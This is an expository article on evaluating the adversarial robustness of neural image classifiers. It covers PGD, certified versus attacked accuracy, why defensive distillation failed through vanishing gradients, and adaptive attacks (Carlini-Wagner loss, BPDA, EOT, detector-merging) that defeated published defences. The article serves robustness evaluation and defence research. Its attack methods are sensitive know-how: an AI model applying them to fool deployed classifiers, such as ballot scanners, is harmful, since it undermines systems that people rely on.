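# Measuring the robustness of neural network defences without relying on a particular attack

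## What a robustness measurement claims

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the standard example of a panda photograph, where the network labels the original correctly and the altered copy wrongly, although the two look the same to a person. A defence is a way of building or training the network, or of processing its inputs, that is meant to make such examples rarer or harder to find. Researchers mostly test a defence by attacking it and counting how often the attack succeeds, so the result depends on how good the attack was. Other methods analyse the network itself to prove, or at least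 estimate, what the best possible attack could do.

Two groups described the problem independently in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, treated it as a security matter and asked how much an attacker must add to a malicious PDF file before a detector lets it pass. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the weakness in image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They produced one for every image they tried on every network they studied, and these were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

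Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than changes chosen to cause errors do. Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with random noise until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Changes chosen to fool it brought accuracy to zero, even though they were about sixteen times smaller. So testing on random disturbances is a poor guide to the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) quantify this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*: if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure.

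### Scores and distances

Nearly all the evidence comes from three collections of images. MNIST holds greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. ImageNet holds photographs of ordinary size, divided into a thousand classes in the usual benchmark version. It is by far the hardest of the three for methods that prove robustness.

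For each class j the network computes a score z_j, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the largest logit is also the most probable one, and that is the label the network returns. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class:

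$$m(x,y) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

Here x is the image and y is its correct label. A positive margin means the network classifies the image correctly. An attacker who wants any wrong answer has to push the margin to zero or below.

The word "slightly" also needs a precise meaning. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and measure a change δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm.

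The two norms allow different kinds of change to an image. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker move each of the 3,072 colour values in an image up or down by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, about 3% of the range. Changing every value by the full 8 steps gives a total change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could instead turn one black pixel white and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

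*RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, allows changes of 8/255 by default and scores defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. A person usually sees a change of this size as faint grain, if at all, but simple detection algorithms flag nearly all of AutoAttack's images at this setting. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) therefore calls the setting unrealistically strong.

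A budget makes sense only if the correct label stays the same for every change it allows. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. No classifier can achieve that, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. Typical budgets are much smaller, about 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives the distance between training images of different classes as about 0.212 and 0.737 respectively. At least on the training images, then, the data do not prevent a classifier from being right throughout every allowed region.

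### The threat model and the worst case

A norm and a budget are part of a threat model, which states what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues ask that it specify the attacker's goal (any wrong label, or one particular wrong label), capabilities and knowledge. They follow an old rule of cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the whole defence works. In practice this means white-box access, where the attacker can read the network's weights and compute its gradients, which show how the scores respond to a small change in each pixel. The defender may keep a secret only if, like a cryptographic key, it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system.

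A threat model makes clear what would refute a claim of robustness. Without one, the claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. If the claim is that a defence withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that needs a larger ℓ2 change does not refute it, however small that change is in ℓ∞. The attack may still show that the defence has little practical use.

Given a threat model, the quantity of interest is robust accuracy: the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. For n test images it is

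$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} m(x_i+\delta,\, y_i) > 0\ \right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the margin stays positive for the worst allowed δ, and 0 otherwise. Since δ can be zero, an image that the network misclassifies unchanged always counts as 0. Robust accuracy therefore can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

The difficulty lies in finding the minimum. At ε = 8/255, each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so there are about 10^3780 allowed images around a single photograph, far too many to try. Random sampling doesn't help much either, because a few thousand draws give a good estimate of an average but very little information about a minimum.

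### Projected gradient descent

An attacker needs only one point where the margin is no longer positive, not the exact minimum. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the reference attack. It uses a loss L, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
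2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has now left the budget, put it back at the edge. This is the projection.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, and perhaps start again from other random points.

For an ℓ∞ budget, steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

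where Π stands for the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2, on the scale from 0 to 255.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on adversarial examples, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Under attacks with the same perturbation budget, its accuracy fell to 56.1% with the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% with 7 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and 45.8% with 20 steps of PGD. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% under the one-step attack and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

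Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They had started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the runs ended at very similar values of the loss, with no outliers. They acknowledged that PGD might miss isolated points with a far higher loss. Their results are good evidence about this family of attacks on the networks they tested, but they are not a proof of robustness for any network.

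### Bounds from both sides

A successful attack proves that a defence is not robust on one image, because anyone can check that the altered image is misclassified. If the attack fails, a different one might still succeed. Attacked accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after an attack, is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and further attacks can lower it but not raise it.

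The 2013 experiments on PDF files by Biggio and colleagues had already shown that a failed attack can be misleading. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious file was almost always enough to fool a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. Neural networks seemed much more robust because their score was nearly flat around most malicious files, so the attack had no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled the altered file towards typical harmless ones, the attack succeeded far more often against the same networks.

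A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the prediction at one input, so it gives a lower bound on the smallest change that does. A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. Most verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin over all changes up to that size, rather than its exact minimum. If the bound is positive, the image is safe against those changes. If it is negative, either an adversarial example exists or the bound is too loose.

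Maleki and Adibi compare two verifiers on a single handwritten 8. The coarser one guaranteed only that the score for "8" would fall no more than 0.036 below the score for "2", so it could not rule out the network mistaking the 8 for a 2. The tighter one guaranteed that "8" would lead by at least 0.179, which rules out that mistake. Certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves stable, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and better verifiers can raise that bound.

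Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and the network classifies 900 of them correctly. An attack changes the answer on 300 of the 900, so at most 600 can be robust. A verifier proves 450 of those 600 safe, so robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60%. The other 150 are undecided because the attack did not break them and the verifier did not prove them safe. A report that gave only one of the two percentages would not show how many images are undecided.

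In practice, the gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy can be narrow or wide. On two small MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, Maleki and Adibi certified 88% of the images, while PGD succeeded on 10% for one network and 12% for the other. Robust accuracy on those images is therefore between 88% and 90% for the first network and exactly 88% for the second. A verifier that needed less computation had certified only 42% for the first network, so most of the images it left uncertified were in fact robust. In another of their MNIST tests the gap was 12 percentage points, with 36% certified and an upper bound of 48%.

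### What kind of answer it is

A verifier must be sound, meaning that it never calls an input robust when it is not. It may answer "unknown", and most verifiers often do. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample. In the example above, it would settle all 150 undecided images and shrink the interval to a single figure. This can take too long, because the problem is NP-complete for common networks, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A complete verifier that reaches its time limit on an image leaves that image undecided.

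Statistical estimates of robustness rely on sampling, and only some come with a guarantee. In randomised smoothing, for example, the classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and the size of the majority gives a radius within which the answer cannot change. Because the vote uses a finite number of copies, this guarantee holds with a stated probability, and a higher probability requires more copies. Other scores estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example and have no guarantee. Readers should check which kind a "robustness score" is before comparing it with a certified accuracy.

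Even a correct proof of robustness covers only the image it was made for. Carlini and colleagues stress that certificates for a test set don't prove anything about new images, which are the ones users care about. For those, the test set gives only a statistical estimate. Another random draw of 1,000 images would typically change the 45% in the example by a percentage point or two, and images of a different kind could change it much more.

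A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently classifies a cat as a dog, a verifier may well prove that it does so under every allowed change to the image. Brau and colleagues add that being robust and being provably robust are separate properties. A network may be hard to fool even if there is no workable way to prove it. With a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

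The extreme case is a network that gives every image the same label. Its label never changes, so it has a valid certificate at every input and for any budget. Mądry and colleagues saw networks that were too small end up giving a constant label when trained against PGD. Certified accuracy counts only images with the right label, so such a network scores only 10% on the CIFAR-10 test set, which has ten classes of equal size.

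## Defensive distillation and vanishing gradients

Defensive distillation is a training method from 2015 that seemed to stop nearly every attack researchers tried on it. Within a year, better attacks had found adversarial examples for every image in the test. The earlier attacks had failed largely because the network's gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

### How the defence works

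Distillation began as a way to compress networks: a small network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large one gives. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence. They kept both networks the same size and used a softmax with a temperature, a number T that divides every logit:

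$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 1, but 51.2% and 48.8% at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
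3. Train a second network, the student, on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the student's temperature to 1 and use it to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues wanted a network whose output changes little when a pixel changes. They expected soft labels to keep the student from fitting its training images too tightly. They showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. They assumed that the weights would preserve this low sensitivity when the temperature drops back to 1 at step 4, but acknowledged that the assumption needed further analysis.

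Papernot et al. tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to pick a few pixels and changes them by a large amount. The attack stops when the network returns a chosen wrong label or when it has changed 112 values. They attacked 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, targeting all nine wrong labels for each image, for a total of 900 attempts per dataset. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unmodified images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

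Distillation also shrank the gradients. Their average size was below 10^-40 on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. They also argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of it.

### Why the attacks failed

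The argument about sensitivity assumes that the logits stay fixed, but training changes them. At T = 100 the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the student learns logits about 100 times larger to match the target probabilities. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the ten logits on MNIST summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

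Suppose the correct class's logit is 500 higher than another class's. Training at T = 100 divides this gap by 100, leaving 5, so the other class gets a probability of roughly e^-5, or 0.7%. At T = 1 the gap stays at 500 and the probability is about e^-500, or 7 × 10^-218. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10^-45, so the computer stores the probability as zero.

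PGD and similar attacks usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where y is the correct label. At T = 1 its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]$$

For the correct class this is 1 − 1 = 0, and for every other class it is 0 − 0 = 0. The gradient with respect to the pixels is a weighted sum of these terms, so it is zero too. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, which is also zero, so the attack never moves from its starting point.

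Step 4 multiplies all logits by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest. An image that fools the student at T = 100 therefore also fools it at T = 1. Step 4 removes the gradients that the attacks need, but it cannot make the student more robust. Any gain in robustness would have to come from training on soft labels.

### The attacks of 2016

In a short note from July 2016, Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA with a few small changes, mainly dividing the logits by T before the softmax to bring the gradients back to a usable size. At T = 100, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed more pixels. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

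Bypassing the softmax does not always help. The original JSMA attack uses logits but still fails on distilled networks, because it gives equal weight to changes in every class's logit, even for classes whose probability is near zero. Large logits make this flaw worse, so the attack may reject a useful pixel because changing it also raises the score of an irrelevant class.

Later that July, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also worked against the one-step fast gradient sign method. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, this attack succeeded on 88.03% of images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at temperature T = 100. They did not test an attack adapted to the defence.

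Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built three stronger attacks, one each for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which is the number of changed pixels. The ℓ2 attack looks for a change δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{j \neq t} z_j(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

Here t is the wrong label the attacker wants. With κ = 0, f is positive when any other class scores higher than t, and zero otherwise. The constant c weighs making the attack succeed against keeping the change small, and the attack searches for a suitable value. Later work calls f the Carlini and Wagner loss. If the attacker accepts any wrong label, the corresponding loss is the negative of the margin.

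The softmax does not appear in f. While f is above its floor of −κ, its gradient is the difference between the gradients of two logits. Multiplying all logits by 100 also multiplies this difference by 100 and does not change its direction. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions, and cross-entropy did worst, although most earlier work had suggested it.

All three attacks succeeded on 100% of images, with and without distillation. They had no fixed budget, so the size of the change matters more than the success rate. These are the average sizes for a randomly chosen wrong label:

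| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value, and the MNIST results support this. On CIFAR-10, however, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances to the adversarial examples found by attack rose by about 80%. Distilled networks also had favourable scores on CLEVER, a statistical estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Even so, the attack distances remained small, and they are only upper bounds on the true minimum.

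On MNIST, raising the distillation temperature made JSMA fail more often without moving adversarial examples further from the clean images. In the original work, JSMA's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to about 25% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same rapid fall when they reran JSMA, but with their ℓ2 attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

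Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Its failure was not evidence of robustness, because the stronger attacks succeeded.

### Attacks that transfer

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another network trained for the same task. Researchers call this transfer. An attacker can therefore avoid the defended network's gradients by attacking an undefended network and reusing the images on the defended one.

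Carlini and Wagner used κ to make such images more reliable. With κ = 20, the search looks for an image on which the wrong class leads by 20, not just barely. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, transfer rose with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. From an ordinary network to a distilled one, it reached 100% only at κ = 40, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it. Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defence run this transfer test, because it works even when the defence blocks gradients completely.

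*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack for cases where the attacker cannot see inside the defended network. The attacker trains a substitute network to imitate the defended one, then attacks the substitute. This method also succeeded against defensive distillation.

### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* also introduced the name "gradient masking" for this kind of defence. Under gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them, so attacked accuracy can be far higher than robust accuracy. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that transferred examples can evade any defence that hides gradients without correcting the wrong predictions.

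An attack that uses no gradients gives a further check. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the label the network returns. The attack found adversarial examples on distilled networks where the fast gradient sign method failed. According to *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019), even some attacks simpler and older than Carlini and Wagner's can get past distillation.

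Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped develop the defence, acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade the original method, and named gradient masking as a cause. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds a class for suspicious inputs. On MNIST, transferred attacks did about as well as direct ones, which suggests less masking. One attack still succeeded at certain settings, and they called their evaluation preliminary.

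Other causes of gradient masking include steps with no useful gradient and random changes to the input. The flat scores that stopped the 2013 attack on PDF classifiers are an early example of it.

### The same fault in other networks

Large logits can arise without distillation. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) examines a CIFAR-10 defence whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD had little effect on it until the researchers divided the logits by a constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) also rescales the logits to attack a later defence that gives training images different weights.

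The Carlini and Wagner loss is much less prone to this problem, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle cause masking again. One remedy is to divide the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which cancels the scale. The FAB attack also uses differences between logits. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that the attack's result stays the same when all logits grow by the same factor.

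Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found vanishing gradients in networks with no defence. They studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The attacker is a compromised printing firm that prints bubbles which look blank to voters but which the machine counts as marked. The task is easy and has only two classes, so a network can become extremely confident. For a ResNet-20, a common type of image network, trained only on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, the gradient was zero at PGD's first step on all 1,000 bubbles tested.

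Mahmood and colleagues traced the cause by hand on one image, whose logits were 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". These give "blank" a probability of about 3 × 10^-43, which is below the range that 32-bit numbers can hold at full precision, and the result came out as zero. A similar image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, so its smaller probability was about 10^-16 and the gradient stayed nonzero. Many graphics processors also use a less precise number format to save time, which can make the problem more frequent.

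The researchers then ran APGD, a version of PGD with no step size to tune, once with cross-entropy as the loss and once with the difference between the two logits. The table gives accuracy under attack at four ℓ∞ budgets. "Mixed" means the training set also contained ambiguous marks.

| Network and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, mixed | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
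| ResNet-20, mixed | logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, mixed | cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, mixed | logit difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

Several of the cross-entropy results cannot reflect real robustness. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so robust accuracy must be zero for any network that tells the two apart. Robust accuracy also cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. Yet the cross-entropy results rise for both the mixed ResNet-20 and VGG-16, another common image network.

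The effect of masking depends on the network and the budget. For the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks, attacks with either loss leave accuracy at 100% at 4/255, and the results differ by only half a percentage point at 16/255. For the one trained on mixed marks, testing with cross-entropy alone would have given an accuracy of 64.7% at 16/255, while attacks with the logit difference caused every image to be misclassified at 4/255.

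## Ensembles, detectors and randomised inputs

After defensive distillation failed, many researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. Others combined several weak defences, changed the input at random, or cleaned it before classification. Most of these defences withstood the attacks their developers tried, then failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

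### Detectors

A detector flags suspected adversarial examples by examining the image or the values inside the network as it processes the image. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first ran their ℓ2 attack unchanged, as an attacker unaware of the detector would, and six detectors did much worse than earlier results suggested. They then adapted the attack to each detector. Against the adapted attacks, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets such as MNIST.

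The original tests had often used weak attacks. One detector, which reads the network's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA. Against the Carlini and Wagner attack, the best version the researchers could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool two programs at once. Where the detector is itself a neural network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single network that has one extra class, "adversarial". Let z_i be the classifier's logits for its N ordinary classes, and let D(x) be the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. The merged network has the scores

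$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} z_i(x) & \text{for } i \le N \\ (D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j z_j(x) & \text{for } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

As long as the largest logit is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector flags the image. If the merged network puts an image in a wrong ordinary class, that image therefore fools both the classifier and the detector, and the usual attack can search for such an image. On MNIST, this attack succeeded every time against a detector that had caught 98% of examples from an attacker unaware of it. The average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

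Some detectors depended on peculiarities of the dataset. One used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered from most to least variable across the training set. The last patterns were unusually strong in adversarial MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner found that these patterns consist mostly of border pixels, which are nearly always black in MNIST because the digits sit in the centre. The attack had brightened these pixels slightly. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and on them the difference between adversarial and ordinary images disappeared. Another detector measured how typical the network's internal values were of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the images they came from.

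The detector that held up best ran the network 30 times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time (dropout), and flagged images for which the answers varied. It caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it. It still detected 60% of the images from the first attack adapted to evade it. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to their own loss function, which was hard to minimise because it used the variation in the probabilities rather than in the logits.

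For a second attempt, Carlini and Wagner fixed the random choices in several ways to get several ordinary networks, then searched for an image that fooled all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The changes it needed were about five times as large as before on CIFAR-10, though still invisible. On MNIST they grew from 2.05 to 3.68, which people could begin to notice. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after their first adapted attack, they would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

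### Combining weak defences

If three detectors each missed 30% of adversarial examples, and their mistakes were independent, only 2.7% would get past all three. This is why combining weak defences is appealing. But an attacker who knows all three detectors can search for an image that gets past them all at once, so their mistakes may not be independent.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations. The first, feature squeezing, combines two methods meant to cover each other's weaknesses. Rounding colours to fewer levels removes small changes to many pixels, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, removes large changes to a few pixels. The system classifies the original image and both squeezed versions, and flags the image if the probabilities differ too much. Its developers reported 99.74% accuracy at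 telling ordinary images from adversarial ones made with the fast gradient sign method and JSMA.

The second combination is a vote among specialists. For each class, one network learns to tell apart the classes that adversarial examples most often confuse with it, and another learns the remaining classes. Ten classes therefore need 20 specialists, and one more network covers all the classes, for a total of 21. The third combination joins three detectors that different groups designed separately, and flags an image if any of them does.

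He and colleagues attacked each combination by adding up the losses of its parts or merging them into one function. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the gradient calculation and simply checked whether the resulting images still worked after rounding. Every attack succeeded on every image, with these average ℓ2 changes:

| Combination | Dataset | Change needed without the defence | Change needed with it |
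|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The combinations made attacks 1.6 to 3.4 times harder. He et al. call even the largest change "very small", but Carlini and Wagner thought people begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at about 3.8. On CIFAR-10, the changes remained imperceptible.

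Most of the gain from feature squeezing on MNIST came from rounding, which alone required a change of 3.86. Adding the filter raised this by only 23%. On CIFAR-10, the attack on rounding alone needed a change of 0.945, more than the attack on the full combination. An image that passes the combined check should nearly always fool the rounded version too, so the higher figure is probably due to a poor search.

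Of the adversarial examples made to evade one of the three separate detectors, between 18% and 96% also evaded another, depending on the pair. He and colleagues suggest that this transfer is one reason the combination added so little. It can only be part of the reason, because the examples made for one of the detectors evaded the other two only about a fifth of the time, and the joint attack still succeeded on every image.

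*ATHENA* (2020) is a later, larger ensemble that trains each member on images altered in a particular way, such as by rotation, blurring or compression, and combines the members' answers by a vote or a similar rule. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) examines an ensemble of this type with 72 transformations, separating reversible ones, such as rotating or flipping the image, from irreversible ones, such as blurring. With reversible transformations, PGD examples made against a single member reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average. With irreversible transformations, accuracy stayed at around 50%, and adding more members made little difference.

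Liao and colleagues concluded that the limited robustness came from the irreversible transformations and not from the number of models. This may overstate what the transformations contribute, because the team tested these ensembles only with transferred examples. They did so because a change computed for a blurred image cannot simply be carried back to the original, although attacks that handle irreversible steps directly had existed since 2018.

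### Obfuscated gradients

Distillation masks gradients as a side effect of training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design makes inevitable. They examined nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

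Shattered gradients occur when some step of the defence has no gradient or a misleading one. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, and the gradient is zero. The remedy is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step g returns nearly the same image, as JPEG compression does, the attacker can pretend for this purpose that it does nothing:

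$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Approximating the defence in the backward direction makes each step of the attack slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. It still has to run the real defence in the forward direction. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both directions, the attack became far weaker or failed.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run. One defence resizes the image to a random size and places it at a random position in a black frame. A gradient computed for one size and position may be useless for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to average the gradient over many random draws t_1, …, t_k at every step:

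$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

An attack using ten random draws per step reduced the accuracy of a defence that switches off neurons at random to 0%. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the resizing defence's accuracy to 0% as well, although its developers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs. Randomness can still be useful, since randomised smoothing uses it to prove robustness.

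Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop of calculations before classifying the image. The gradient is a product of one factor per round, so it can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. One remedy is to find a function h whose outputs the loop g leaves unchanged, write the image as x = h(z), and search over z. Since g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can leave the loop out of the gradient calculation.

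Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the closest image that a generative model can produce. They found adversarial examples among the model's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual defence finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors made the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images, so Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that they defeated only partially.

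For several of the other defences, Athalye and colleagues give the accuracy that the developers had reported under attack alongside their own result:

| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compression, patching and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
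| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training alone, in the version by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy at the same budget. Adding thermometer encoding therefore lowered the real accuracy, even though the reported accuracy rose. In the original results, examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can also use transferred examples, so these results already showed that the 80% was too high.

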